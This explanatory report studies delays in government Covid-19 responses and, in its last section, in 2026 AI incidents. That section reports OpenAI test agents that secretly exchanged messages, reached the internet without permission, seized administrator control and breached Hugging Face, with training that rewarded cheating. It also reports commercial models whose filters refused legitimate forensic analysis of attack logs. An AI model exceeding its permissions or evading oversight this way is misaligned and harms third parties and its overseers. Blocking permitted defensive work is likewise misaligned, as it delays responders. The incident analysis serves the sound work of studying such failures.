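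By waiting, the government also lost the chance to see whether stricter measures, short of an order to stay at home, would work. The Inquiry suggests that if these had come before 16 March, a mandatory lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. Infected people usually take more than a week to become ill enough for hospital, so by 23 March there was almost no evidence of whether the advisory measures were working. Intensive care beds in London were about to run out, and ministers could not wait for more evidence. In her statement on the *Module 2 Report*, Hallett said that by then they had no choice.

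Execution was the fastest stage, since the lockdown began as soon as Johnson announced it. Milder options were harder to carry out. Testing and tracing could not cope with a pandemic, so the government could not isolate only infected people. None of the UK's four governments had a plan for ending the lockdown.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The most widely reported estimate in the Inquiry's report is that a lockdown on or just after 16 March, a week earlier than the real one, would have reduced first-wave deaths in England (those up to 1 July 2020) by 48%, or about 23,000. The estimate comes from modelling that BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* dates to 2021 and GB News attributes to Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London.

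The figures match those in a paper from that team, *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England*, by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021). They fitted a model of transmission in the community and in care homes to regional data on the epidemic, then ran it again with the lockdown a week earlier. Estimated deaths in the first wave fell by 23,000, from 48,600 to 25,600. The 95% range for deaths with the earlier lockdown was 15,900 to 38,400, so it could have prevented anywhere from about 10,000 to about 33,000 deaths.

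Even 23,000 seems too low at first. If infections were doubling every three and a half days, they would quadruple in a week, so locking down a week earlier should have prevented three quarters of the deaths. The modelled reduction of 48% implies that infections only roughly doubled in that week.

The most likely explanation is that growth had already slowed by then. The week began on 16 March, when the government asked people to avoid one another, and many had started earlier. SAGE's estimate on 23 March was based on people who had already fallen ill, most of whom had caught the virus a week or more before, so it reflected the epidemic before the advisory measures took effect. Care homes probably matter too, because closing shops and offices does little to stop an infection that is already inside a care home. The formula for steady growth would therefore have overstated the harm caused by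 this week of delay. It would fit the first half of March better, when little was slowing the virus, so avoiding a week of delay then would probably have prevented more harm.

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two long-standing critics of lockdown, object that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as historical fact, as Johnston (2026) reported for GB News in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. They have a point about the wording, because the Inquiry states in its executive summary that modelling "has established" the reduction in deaths, and gives the figure without the range. Elsewhere in the report, it warns that models are only tools for understanding what a decision might do, not predictions.

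Whatever the exact number, the case for an earlier lockdown holds if infections were rising in the week of 16 March and a lockdown reduced contact more than advice did. Both are very likely. The Inquiry also relied on more than one model, since it accepted what it calls the consensus of the evidence, that lockdown should have come a week sooner.

A better objection is that the estimate stops on 1 July. People who avoided the virus in spring could still catch it in winter, so an earlier lockdown might have only postponed some of the 23,000 deaths. It would have prevented others, because doctors had learned to treat the disease better by winter and vaccination began in December. The estimate covers only the first wave, but newspapers often reported it as if it covered the whole pandemic.

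Other critics attacked the Inquiry. BBC News reported on the day of publication that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser in 2020, had complained that it failed to get statements from "crucial people" and suppressed information about his efforts to reorganise government for a crisis. The Inquiry's second volume lists its witnesses and summarises the evidence it requested and received, so readers can partly check the complaint about missing statements. Some opponents of lockdown think the governments should never have imposed one. The Inquiry disagrees, saying that by 23 March all four governments had clear advice that the alternative was an unacceptable number of deaths, but it blames them for letting the situation reach that point.

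These judgements are easier to make in hindsight, and *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025) reports that Hallett acknowledged politicians and officials were under "extreme pressure". Still, avoiding most of the failings she identifies for February did not require knowing the future. Officials knew how few people they could test, and the Cabinet could have met.

### The second test, in autumn 2020

Cases rose again in the autumn. By then the governments knew how the virus spread and had seen the harm caused by locking down late, and this time they chose different measures.

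| Nation | What its government did | What the Inquiry concluded |
|---|---|---|
| England | Imposed weak restrictions despite warnings, then a second national lockdown on 5 November | A short lockdown in late September or early October could have made the November one shorter, or possibly avoided it |
| Wales | Received advice on 5 October to tighten restrictions, and began a two-week "firebreak" lockdown on 23 October | Too late |
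| Northern Ireland | Began a four-week lockdown on 16 October, after advice that it needed six weeks | Political divisions made decisions chaotic |
| Scotland | Quickly imposed strict measures in the areas where cases were rising | Cases grew more gradually, and Scotland avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn |

The autumn of 2020 is better evidence about decision-making than the spring. The four governments faced the same virus and could draw on much the same science, so poor detection can't explain much of the difference between their responses. Wales took 18 days to act on a clear warning. If infections were doubling every two weeks, they would have grown to about two and a half times their starting level in that time, compared with 35 times at the pace of March 2020.

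Scotland's greater speed is harder to explain. A small group of ministers held most of the authority there, while the Welsh Cabinet took part fully and decided mostly by consensus. A small group may decide quickly or just as easily put off a decision, depending on whether its members want to act. Johnson's government also bypassed its Cabinet much of the time, and it was slow in both waves. The Inquiry describes a "toxic and chaotic culture" at the centre of that government. In Northern Ireland, ministers from rival parties shared power and each department could act largely on its own, which made a joint decision difficult.

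Local measures may also have been easier in Scotland because of where its cases were. Scotland had relaxed its restrictions more gradually than England over the summer, so the two countries entered autumn in different positions. One good autumn in one country is weak evidence for a theory, and Scotland's lead did not last. At the end of the year, a more transmissible variant, Alpha, spread through the UK. The Inquiry considers this entirely foreseeable, yet all four governments waited until infections were critical before returning to lockdown.

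Ministers did better in 2021. After the Delta variant appeared in March, they delayed the planned easing of restrictions so more people could be vaccinated first. Postponing an easing is much easier than ordering a new lockdown, because the restrictions are already in place and stay there if ministers hesitate.

### The ten lessons

The Inquiry ends its second volume with ten lessons for pandemics and other civil emergencies. The first two are about planning. Governments should prepare for several scenarios, separately and in combination, because the slogan "ready for flu, ready for anything" turned out to be false. They should work out beforehand which measures suit which threat. For example, contact tracing is less useful against influenza, which passes between people in two or three days and often causes no symptoms, but it might be central to the response to a disease like SARS. The Inquiry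 wants mandatory lockdown kept as a last resort.

The third and fourth lessons are that a government should state its objectives as soon as possible after an emergency begins, and should already have a framework for decisions. The framework should include criteria for stepping measures up and for declaring the emergency over, and should set out the likely drawbacks of each measure. Advisers would then know from the start how far ministers were willing to go, which SAGE did not.

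Lessons five and six are to act early and to act decisively. Vallance told the Inquiry that the most important thing he had learned was to impose restrictions "earlier than you would like", and harder and more broadly. The Inquiry agrees, and says that acting before the evidence is definitive can keep choices open, because a government that waits may have only extreme measures left.

The Inquiry doesn't say how early is too early. The American swine flu programme of 1976 was also early and decisive, but the pandemic it was meant to stop never came. Lesson six suggests a partial answer, which is to make early use of measures that people can live with for a long time, such as contact tracing and face coverings. These do far less harm than a lockdown if the alarm proves false.

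The Inquiry's ninth lesson is that governments should decide in advance what data they will need and how they will collect it, and get the figures to decision-makers in as close to real time as possible. They should review how a new disease behaves and use the results as the main triggers for action. They should also expect to know little at first and decide beforehand how they will act anyway. This last step would have helped most in February 2020. For instance, a rule to assume the virus was already spreading once a case of unknown origin appeared would have let ministers act without an accurate count. The Inquiry leaves governments to set the triggers themselves.

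The remaining lessons are to work across government, communicate openly with the public and present data so that people who aren't scientists can use them. For example, a minister who hears that cases are "doubling every three days" needs to know how many cases to expect in a fortnight.

### The government's response

The UK Government (2026) said in March that it broadly agreed with the report's 19 formal recommendations, which include time limits and regular reporting on the use of emergency powers. It had already made some of the changes. In April 2025, seven months before the report appeared, it updated the Amber Book, its guide to managing a crisis in central government. The new version recommends two Cabinet committees by default, one for strategy and one for operations, and explains how to set up a taskforce if the crisis drags on. This is close to the arrangement Johnson's government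 reached in May 2020, after two months of improvising. Officials have also drafted a plan for each catastrophic risk that sets out which structures should start work and how they should make decisions.

The chief scientific advisers of the devolved governments will now be invited to SAGE from the start of an emergency. They will usually attend as observers, but may participate fully depending on the emergency and their expertise. The Inquiry had also recommended a forum for all four heads of government to meet regularly during a pandemic, starting when decisions pass from COBR to each nation's own committees.

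Most of the improvements the government lists first concern roles, committees and communication. They should speed up escalation and might prevent another handover in the middle of a crisis. They would help less in a month like February 2020 if the committees existed but nobody thought the matter urgent enough to call them. To cover that case, a plan would have to require someone to convene a meeting when a specified event occurs.

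The government was more guarded about publishing scientific advice. The Inquiry wants advice and minutes published routinely and as early as possible, with exceptions for matters such as national security. The government promised to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable, but said that full disclosure might not always be appropriate and that ministers should weigh the risks at the time. In 2020 SAGE's advice became public only from 29 May, more than two months after lockdown began. If it had been public in early March, scientists outside the group could have checked SAGE's estimate of the doubling time while there was still a chance to correct it.

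## What let other governments act earlier?

The governments of the UK and New Zealand both announced lockdowns on 23 March 2020. By then the UK had reported 335 deaths from Covid-19, while New Zealand had just over 100 known cases and no deaths. New Zealand's government therefore acted several doublings earlier in its epidemic.

### Six governments in one fortnight

For each place, the table lists the first measure that closed much of public life or shut the border to most foreigners. Sweden never ordered a general lockdown, so its row lists its first national limit on gatherings.

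| Government | Measure | Known cases | Who decided | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 11 March: banned gatherings of more than 500 people | About 500 | The government, on its public health agency's advice | Existing public order law |
| Denmark | 11 March: announced the closure of schools and sent most public employees home | About 500 | The prime minister and her government | New emergency powers, which parliament passed in a day |
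| Norway | 12 March: closed schools, nurseries and many businesses | 489 the day before | The Directorate of Health, with ministers' backing | An urgency clause in the infection control law |
| Taiwan | 19 March: closed the border to most foreigners | About 100 | The Central Epidemic Command Center | Existing disease control law |
| New Zealand | 19 March: closed the border to most foreigners; 25 March: lockdown | 20 on 18 March; just over 100 when it announced the lockdown | The government; the director-general of health signed the lockdown order | Health Act 1956, with epidemic and civil defence laws |
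| Australia | 20 March: closed the border to most foreigners | Under 1,000 | The federal government | Existing migration and biosecurity laws |

All six governments acted within about two weeks of one another. They differed more in how far the virus had spread by then and in what they had done in January and February, when there was little sign of it.

### Norway: a poor forecast and a fast decision

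*Myndighetenes håndtering av koronapandemien* (2021), by the independent commission Koronakommisjonen, reconstructs Norway's decision almost hour by hour from emails, minutes and interviews. Norway's government had no better information than the UK's.

In January and again in February, the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, the country's main body of epidemiologists, modelled the following six weeks. It assumed that each infected person would infect either 1.4 or 2.5 others, and that either one or 50 undetected cases would arrive from abroad. The results ranged from a few dozen infections to several thousand. Both times the institute told readers to expect fewer than 100, and it never explained why it had chosen the bottom of its range. It later estimated that two to three thousand infected people had come home from that winter's holidays, many of them from the Alps. On 9 March ministers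 saw slides suggesting that Norway would take about 100 days to reach its first 1,000 known cases. By 11 March the country had 489, 212 more than the day before.

The institute also resisted early measures. On 7 March it advised that most events could go ahead as normal and that shaking hands was fine for the time being. Even in its report of 12 March, the day of the shutdown, it recommended little beyond hygiene, testing, contact tracing and less travel from affected areas.

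But Norway had another health agency, the Directorate of Health, which could act on its own authority. The government later told parliament that the emergency powers in the infection control law had been active since January, when the authorities classified the new virus as a danger to public health. The directorate's leaders had also been more willing than the institute to consider drastic measures, and a memo they discussed on 11 February listed school closures.

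On the afternoon of 11 March, the top civil servant in the health ministry called the director of health, Bjørn Guldvog, to a meeting with the minister that evening, partly to tell him that ministers would support him if he took drastic action. Around midnight Guldvog's staff finished a four-page list of possible measures, with a note that it was the best they could do in 60 minutes. Early the next morning the prime minister's chief of staff, who had not heard about the meeting, emailed the health minister to propose that they "press the big button". The institute's experts had 15 minutes to comment on the list. They advised against closing nurseries and primary schools, but the directorate closed them anyway. It finished the list at one o'clock, and the prime minister, Erna Solberg, announced the measures at two.

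The commission could not identify a single person who started this. Several people and agencies had reached the same conclusion within a day or two, for overlapping reasons. Doctors had found cases with no link to travel. Reports from hospitals in northern Italy were alarming, Denmark had closed its schools the evening before, and the EU's disease control agency had urged strict measures at once in a draft it circulated. Norwegian parents were keeping children at home, and some towns had begun closing schools themselves.

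Interpretation failed in Norway much as it did in the UK, but fewer people had to be persuaded before somebody could act. The directorate could act even if the institute's forecast misled ministers. The commission concluded that it was right to act, because the authorities might have lost their chance to regain control if they had waited for more knowledge.

### Denmark and Sweden: leaders and their experts

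In Denmark, the pressure to act came more clearly from the top of government. On 27 February, the day of the country's first positive test, Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen took the matter away from the health authorities and put it before the cabinet's security committee, where ministers sat with the heads of the intelligence services. The health authorities still thought the virus posed no serious threat to Denmark. According to the Danish Parliament's *Managing the Covid-19-Crisis* (2021), a study by five professors, the health authorities relied on their experience of influenza and adapted slowly, and the Danish Health Authority was reluctant to give the government the answers it wanted.

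Frederiksen's government lacked the legal powers for what it planned. Nobody had thoroughly revised the infectious diseases act since 1979. The government asked parliament to suspend its normal procedure, and parliament passed the first emergency bills unanimously within a day. The changes moved power from regional epidemic boards to the health minister and left the Danish Health Authority with an advisory role. A government evidently doesn't need legal powers already in place if its legislature can act that quickly, though the haste also caused problems.

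Sweden's government followed its public health agency much more closely. The country's Corona Commission found that the measures of February and March 2020 were "too few" and came "too late", The Local reported. But the commission praised the decision to keep most schools open and was not convinced that long or repeated lockdowns were necessary.

The Danish investigators concluded that political choice mattered more than institutions. They compared Denmark with Norway, Germany and Sweden, and found that Denmark, Norway and Germany took similar measures at similar times despite having quite different institutions. This made them sceptical of the common view that Sweden's course is explained by its constitution, which gives expert agencies unusual independence from ministers. Four countries can't settle the question, and the investigators could read government documents but could not interview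 ministers or officials. The Norwegian evidence supports their conclusion, though. Norway's epidemiologists also wanted to hold back strict measures until infection was widespread, and other people in government decided not to wait.

### New Zealand, Australia and Taiwan: the border

New Zealand's government acted before the country had a Covid-19 case. In late January officials rated the risk of spread to the country as low. Within the week, at 8 p.m. on Saturday 1 February, the Cabinet held an emergency meeting by phone, according to the NZ Herald. It gave a group of seven ministers the power to decide on the outbreak response and border restrictions. By the next morning the country was restricting travellers from mainland China, according to the timeline in the High Court of New Zealand's *Borrowdale v Director-General of Health* (2020). The first case came almost four weeks later. For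 part of that time, the UK's Cabinet and its emergency committee were not meeting.

Handing power to a small group meant later border decisions did not need the full Cabinet. The government also announced its four alert levels on 21 March, two days before it used the higher ones, so people had some idea what the top level would mean. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Part 7* adds that officials ran models and simulation exercises in March, which informed the choice to eliminate the virus rather than slow it.

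The Royal Commission that examined New Zealand's Covid-19 response credits the border closure with preventing large-scale transmission, but considers even this too slow. The Spinoff's *Covid-19 Royal Commission releases first report* (2024) summarises the commission's first-phase findings, including that some Pacific countries avoided lockdowns altogether by closing their borders sooner. The commission also thinks New Zealand needed lockdowns partly because its public health system was too weak to offer much else.

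Taiwan opened its Central Epidemic Command Center on 20 January 2020, the day before it confirmed its first case, and barred residents of mainland China on 6 February. It got through the year without a general lockdown. In *Covid-19 Inquiry*, Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues attribute part of Taiwan's success to a mechanism for closing the border quickly. They want New Zealand to adopt one that applies when a disease exceeds a set level of infectiousness and severity.

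The usual explanation for Taiwan's speed is its experience with SARS, a coronavirus that killed dozens of people there in 2003. South Korea had a similar shock from MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015. This explanation is plausible but remains an inference, and Canada does not fit it well. SARS killed more than 40 people in and around Toronto, yet Canada was not especially fast in 2020. Perhaps such experience helps mainly when it leads a government to make permanent changes, as when Taiwan built a national command centre after SARS.

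Australia restricted arrivals from mainland China on 1 February and closed its border to most foreigners the day after New Zealand did. Baker and colleagues note that one of the Australian government's first steps after its Covid-19 Response Inquiry reported in 2024 was to set up a national centre for disease control. Australia had acted early without one, so the centre may help more with interpreting the next warning than with speeding up the border decision.

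### Did speed cause the better outcomes?

The Scandinavian countries make the best comparison. On 11 March, Sweden, Denmark and Norway each had roughly 500 known cases, and Sweden had the fewest per head because it has nearly twice as many people as either neighbour. By the end of June, about 500 people per million had died of Covid-19 in Sweden, about 100 in Denmark and fewer than 50 in Norway. These are rich neighbouring countries with similar health systems, so a gap this large is hard to explain unless the early closures in Denmark and Norway prevented many deaths.

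They may not explain all of it, because the number of infections that arrived also differed. Stockholm's schools had their winter break a week later than Oslo's, when the virus had spread further in the Alpine resorts. In Norway, the institute modelled at most 50 undetected arrivals, but the real number was 40 to 60 times as high. That amounts to between five and six doublings, or 16 to 18 days of growth if infections double every three days. Only 11 days separated Norway's shutdown from the UK's, so a country could easily lose more time because of when its school holiday fell than because its government decided slowly.

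However, delay is no less harmful for a government unlucky enough to have more imported cases. Even with ten times as many, a government that acts one doubling time earlier halves the number of people infected when it acts.

Voluntary behaviour also complicates the comparison, because some of the fall in contact would have happened without the national order. Koronakommisjonen, Norway's coronavirus commission, pointed out that some children would have stayed home even if schools had not closed nationally, since parents and towns were already acting on their own. The commission said it had no empirical basis for judging what each closure achieved. But it thought that closing schools kept many parents at home, which reduced infection among adults even if children spread the virus little.

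Comparisons across more countries support the same conclusion but have a selection problem. Baker and colleagues report that New Zealand, Australia, Singapore, Taiwan and China, which all tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it, had low or negative excess mortality in the first two years. Excess mortality is the number of deaths above the number expected from earlier years, so it avoids differences in how countries count Covid-19 deaths. New Zealand and Australia kept excess mortality low through 2024, and the countries that pursued elimination did not suffer more economic harm than others.

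Four of these five are islands or city-states that can control who enters. Geography alone wasn't enough, since the UK is also a group of islands, but it may have been close to necessary. Countries also tend to be listed as eliminators because elimination worked for them. Baker and colleagues have long argued for elimination, and their comparison can't separate the effect of acting early from the effects of strictness, borders and luck.

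The comparison also depends on the period it covers. Most estimates put Sweden's excess mortality for 2020 to 2022 among the lowest in Europe, close to that of its neighbours. Mats Melin, who chaired the Swedish commission, noted that countries with stricter rules had not always done better. Early measures may have only postponed some deaths, and the same doubt applies to the estimate of 23,000 for England. In January 2021, the Danish investigators thought it was much too early to judge the overall strategy.

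Still, acting early made it possible for New Zealand to eliminate the virus, a benefit that a comparison of death rates may not show. On 4 May it had no new cases for the first time in 49 days, and by 9 June it had recorded 1,504 cases and 22 deaths. Contact tracers can follow every chain of infection when there are hundreds of cases but not when there are hundreds of thousands, and by late March elimination was no longer a realistic choice for the UK. A small delay at the wrong moment can therefore do more harm than the growth formula implies, because it removes the best option. In an AI incident, the equivalent moment might be the hour when a stolen model is still on one server.

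### What the inquiries criticised

Much of the criticism of the governments that acted fast concerned law. New Zealand's leaders told everyone to stay at home from 26 March, but the director-general of health had signed an order that only closed premises and banned outdoor gatherings. A court found that the stay-at-home requirement had no legal basis for the first nine days, until a second order provided one. Buddle Findlay's *Responding to COVID-19*, a law firm's summary of the judgment, explains that the director-general did have the power to impose a nationwide lockdown. Officials could have drafted a suitable order years earlier, so acting lawfully need not have taken any longer.

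Norway's commission was harsher. It accepted the closures but held that the government should have made such an important decision in a formal meeting, as the constitution requires, and the government later agreed. Nobody kept minutes of the evening meeting on 11 March, and Guldvog threw away many of his notes from those days. Nobody had assessed how closing schools would affect children either, including those at risk of violence at home, whom teachers are often the first to notice.

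The authorities were partly to blame for the time pressure. A month of quiet preparation would have improved the decision without delaying it, but the commission found no sign that, after the memo of 11 February, the directorate weighed up the measures in it or warned other parts of government. In late February Norway's civil protection agency offered to analyse the social effects of strict measures, including whether to impose them early or late. It got permission on 10 March and was given a few hours to finish.

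In Denmark, the investigators concluded that the rushed legislation had damaged parliamentary democracy. Parliament had given ministers wide powers and had little control over how they used them. The government also tended to give the impression that it was strictly following its health authorities' advice, when it had often gone further. To strengthen parliament's control, the government and a majority of parties agreed in December 2020 to create a standing parliamentary committee that could block a minister's draft orders. The emergency laws and the ministers' orders also had expiry dates, though ministers often postponed the dates on their orders.

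Central control also caused delays, and a structure that works for one urgent decision may work badly for the many that follow. The Danish investigators found that central control created bottlenecks and raised the risk of mistakes because so many detailed decisions had to pass through a few offices. According to an English summary from the Norwegian Government, the second report of Norway's commission described a similar pattern, with ministers settling small matters as well as large ones.

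Denmark's government also failed to revise its early estimates. It planned hospital capacity around a worst case and gave Covid-19 patients priority over others. The forecasts were too high, and hospitals had spare beds as a result. Planning for the worst case was probably reasonable in March, when the growth rate was very uncertain, but it became harder to defend with each week of data.

New Zealand had the most trouble ending its elimination strategy. After eliminating the virus in mid-2020, it had more than a year with very little transmission, but the inquiry's first-phase report found that the government did not make the best use of that time. When the more infectious Delta variant reached Auckland in August 2021, the government had no "plan b". Chris Hipkins, the former Covid-19 response minister, told the inquiry that the government had needed a group further removed from daily events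 to plan the next steps, but "we had everyone focused on 'right now'". Ministers were also reluctant to say openly that elimination was over, because they expected a bad public reaction.

The second-phase report of the NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned, *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), judges the response good overall but finds that the government was too slow to adapt it to later variants. 1News' *Final Covid verdict* (2026) reports that Auckland's lockdown lasted six days longer than the director-general of health had recommended, and that the boundary between Auckland and Northland stayed in place over Christmas after advice that it could reopen. Six days is not much in a lockdown of several months, and the first-phase report even described the length as justified because it gave Māori and Pacific communities more time to get vaccinated. But that report also noted that two Australian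 states had reopened at lower vaccination rates with no associated rise in cases.

The more serious problem was that nothing obliged ministers to reconsider the strategy. The Royal Commission recommends that governments present elimination as temporary from the start, and that a legal duty to report to parliament or an independent board force regular reviews. This makes sense because the people who ordered a measure may be the least likely to ask whether it was right. Neustadt and Fineberg wanted something similar after the swine flu programme of 1976.

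Australia's inquiry also found that trust in government had fallen during the pandemic, and that the public would probably not accept many of the same measures again. The first response may therefore make the next one slower.

### What a government can prepare

Inquiries credit some of the early movers' advantages directly, and others are guesses, however sensible.

| Advantage | Evidence that it helped | Can a government build it beforehand? |
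|---|---|---|
| Legal powers already in force | Norway's commission calls its infection control law crucial; Denmark managed without | Yes, including draft orders |
| A body that can act without the full cabinet | Documented in Norway and New Zealand; its effect on speed is an inference | Yes |
| A standing command centre | Taiwan had one; the effect is an inference | Yes |
| Experience of SARS or MERS | An inference, with Canada as a counterexample | Only in part, through exercises |
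| Control of the border | New Zealand's Royal Commission credits it | The procedure, but not the geography |
| Public trust and paid sick leave | Norway's commission credits both with helping people follow the rules | Over years, but not during an emergency |
| A leader willing to go beyond expert advice | The Danish investigators credit political choice | No |
| Few infections arriving early | An inference from travel patterns | No |

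Lex-Atlas' *Independent commission finds lack of preparedness for the pandemic* reports that Norway's commission gave particular weight to the country's welfare system. People on full sick pay could afford to stay at home, and many others could work from there. A quick order achieves little if people can't obey it, and that includes an order to shut down software that a hospital has no substitute for.

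A government can't count on having a bold prime minister, but it can reduce how much boldness an early decision takes. Guldvog acted within hours of learning that ministers would support him. If they had settled that in February, he would not have needed the meeting. Denmark's announcement also helped Norway, since it is easier to close schools the day after a neighbour does. But some government has to go first, and one that relies on its neighbours to do so will be late whenever they are waiting too.

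Preparing a detailed plan for the wrong event can also slow a response, because officials may defend the plan while the harm doubles. Norway's influenza plan advised against closing borders or quarantining people who might be infected, and in principle against restricting the population's activities. The Norwegian Government told parliament that the decisions that helped the country most were not based on existing plans. Denmark's health authorities were slow to adapt for much the same reason. Powers, draft orders and a clear line of authority are useful in many emergencies, including ones that nobody has described yet.

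## Where was time lost in the AI incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, 54 days after some of its staff had first seen agents use the internet without permission. The longest gap between warnings was the first, which lasted 32 days.

### The warnings at OpenAI

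Most of the dates come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The company trains and tests its models in closed environments, many of which have no direct access to the internet. In May, some agents that should have been working separately began leaving messages for one another on an internal server. On 26 May, agents got onto the internet, and at about the same time an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access. OpenAI does not describe any response to what the team saw.

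The next warning came on 27 June, when a security monitor flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software, and they too saw that agents were exchanging messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents knocked the server out. Monitors raised another alert on 5 July, and responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. This time staff moved fast. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening a security incident. But the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message exchange or see why it mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC, agents were on the internet again, and by the afternoon of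 8 July they had a new way to exchange messages.

| From | To | Interval | Where the time went |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: a team sees forbidden internet access | 27 June: security alert | 32 days | Interpretation and escalation |
| 27 June: on-call staff advise against stopping the test | 5 July: second alert; staff take the server offline | 8 days | Decision |
| 5 July: server offline | 7 July: tests resume | 2 days | A pause for repairs |
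| 7 July: tests resume | 11 July: agents breach Hugging Face | 4 days | Detection |
| 11 July: breach | 19 July, 12:03 UTC: third alert | 8 days | Detection |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC: third alert | 17:37 UTC: responders begin stopping the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes | Interpretation, decision and execution |
| 20 July: OpenAI links its agents to the breach | 25 July: OpenAI stops training the main model involved | 5 days | Decision and execution |

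During the 32 days, one team had the information, but it either didn't reach anyone with the authority to act or didn't alarm them. OpenAI doesn't explain which. Detection looks even slower if counted from 20 April, when an agent first left a file of its own on the server, 36 days before the team noticed anything. But a single stray file probably wouldn't have worried anyone.

Restarting the tests probably did the most damage, although the pause before it lasted only two days and other intervals were longer. Staff had closed the routes they knew about but had not dealt with the agents' behaviour, and agents found another route within a day.

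The early delay may also have changed the model. Most of the attack came from agents running an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained partly during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet. Its training rewarded whatever got a task done, including some forms of cheating. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply over one of the training runs. When staff rebuilt the server on 5 and 6 July, agents running this model set up the new message exchange. Rebuilding the server didn't change what the model had already learned, so the behaviour might have been much easier to stop in May than in July.

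### Hugging Face's weekend

Agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face early on Saturday 11 July. Once they could run commands on one of its machines, they took less than 13 hours to gain high-level control over several parts of its infrastructure. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, or roughly five a minute.

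Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on Thursday 16 July. The company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which means between two and five days after it began. It detected the intrusion after AI tools that sort its security alerts connected several weak signals. Hugging Face also reported changing its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It didn't say how long this took before, but the change suggests that the company lost some time over the weekend.

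To reconstruct what the intruder had done, the defenders then needed an AI model to read a log of more than 17,000 events, many of them real attack commands. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safety filters unexpectedly blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Tom's Hardware identifies the models as Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model, both made by Anthropic. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download), and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

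Hugging Face has not said how much time it lost to the refusals. It probably lost little compared with the days before detection, since the whole analysis took hours instead of the usual days. But a few hours would matter a lot while an intruder was still active, and responders can avoid losing them by choosing and testing a model before they need it. Hugging Face recommends this, and adds that it isn't arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

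In its disclosure, Hugging Face described an attack by a swarm of autonomous agents and said nobody yet knew which model was behind them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. By the time OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI.

### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

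The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, shortly after five in the morning at the company's San Francisco headquarters. It concerned unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems. While responders investigated, agents gained further control at 14:43, 15:59 and 16:35. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

Acting within two and a half hours of the alert would probably have prevented all three of those steps, while acting within four and a quarter hours would have prevented only the last. This is the clearest case in the sequence of harm growing while people were working on it, and it happened within a single morning in California.

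The responders stopped the tests before they understood what had happened. At 17:37 they had no reason to connect the alert with Hugging Face. They made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation. In the first hours of that day, OpenAI's staff also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and later blocked ExploitGym from running at all. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

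Stopping the model took much longer than stopping the test. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. OpenAI ended training and use of the main model and its derivatives on 25 July. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed earlier, which suggests that a company may not know everywhere its model is running even when it owns all the hardware.

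By 19 July, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for about six days, so the delay after Hugging Face's disclosure probably added little to the damage there. This was luck, because many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July, before OpenAI knew about the attack.

### What outside investigators could check

Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), is the best evidence of how fast the agents' activity grew. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

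The main exchange began with one agent on the evening of 8 July, and more than 50 had joined within a few hours. If that took four hours, the number of agents doubled about every 45 minutes. Growth then slowed to roughly one doubling a day, reaching 1,200 agents by 13 July. OpenAI had launched only tens of thousands of agents, and most of them never found the exchange, so a forecast that extended the first evening's growth would have been far too high, at billions of agents by the next night.

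OpenAI also added new participants without knowing it, because many of the agents it launched in further batches on 10 and 11 July joined in. Pausing new launches would therefore have slowed the growth, even if OpenAI had done nothing about the agents already running. A pause would have been an easy precaution on 7 July, when OpenAI had just found agents in control of one of its servers.

The investigators looked mostly at 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded the incidents during training and OpenAI's own response, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. So there is independent evidence of what the agents did, but only the company's account of what its staff knew and decided. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without an explicit note. Nobody outside the company has published the on-call staff's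 messages from 27 June. The US Senate has begun an investigation that might obtain them.

### Would better monitoring have been enough?

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with those warning signs. OpenAI doesn't say which signals it means or who should have acted on them.

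OpenAI has expanded a system that monitors its models' actions and the reasoning they write out as they work. The company estimates that this system would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, which means by early on 10 July at the latest. If responders had then taken five and a half hours, as they did on 19 July, they would have stopped the tests most of a day before the breach.

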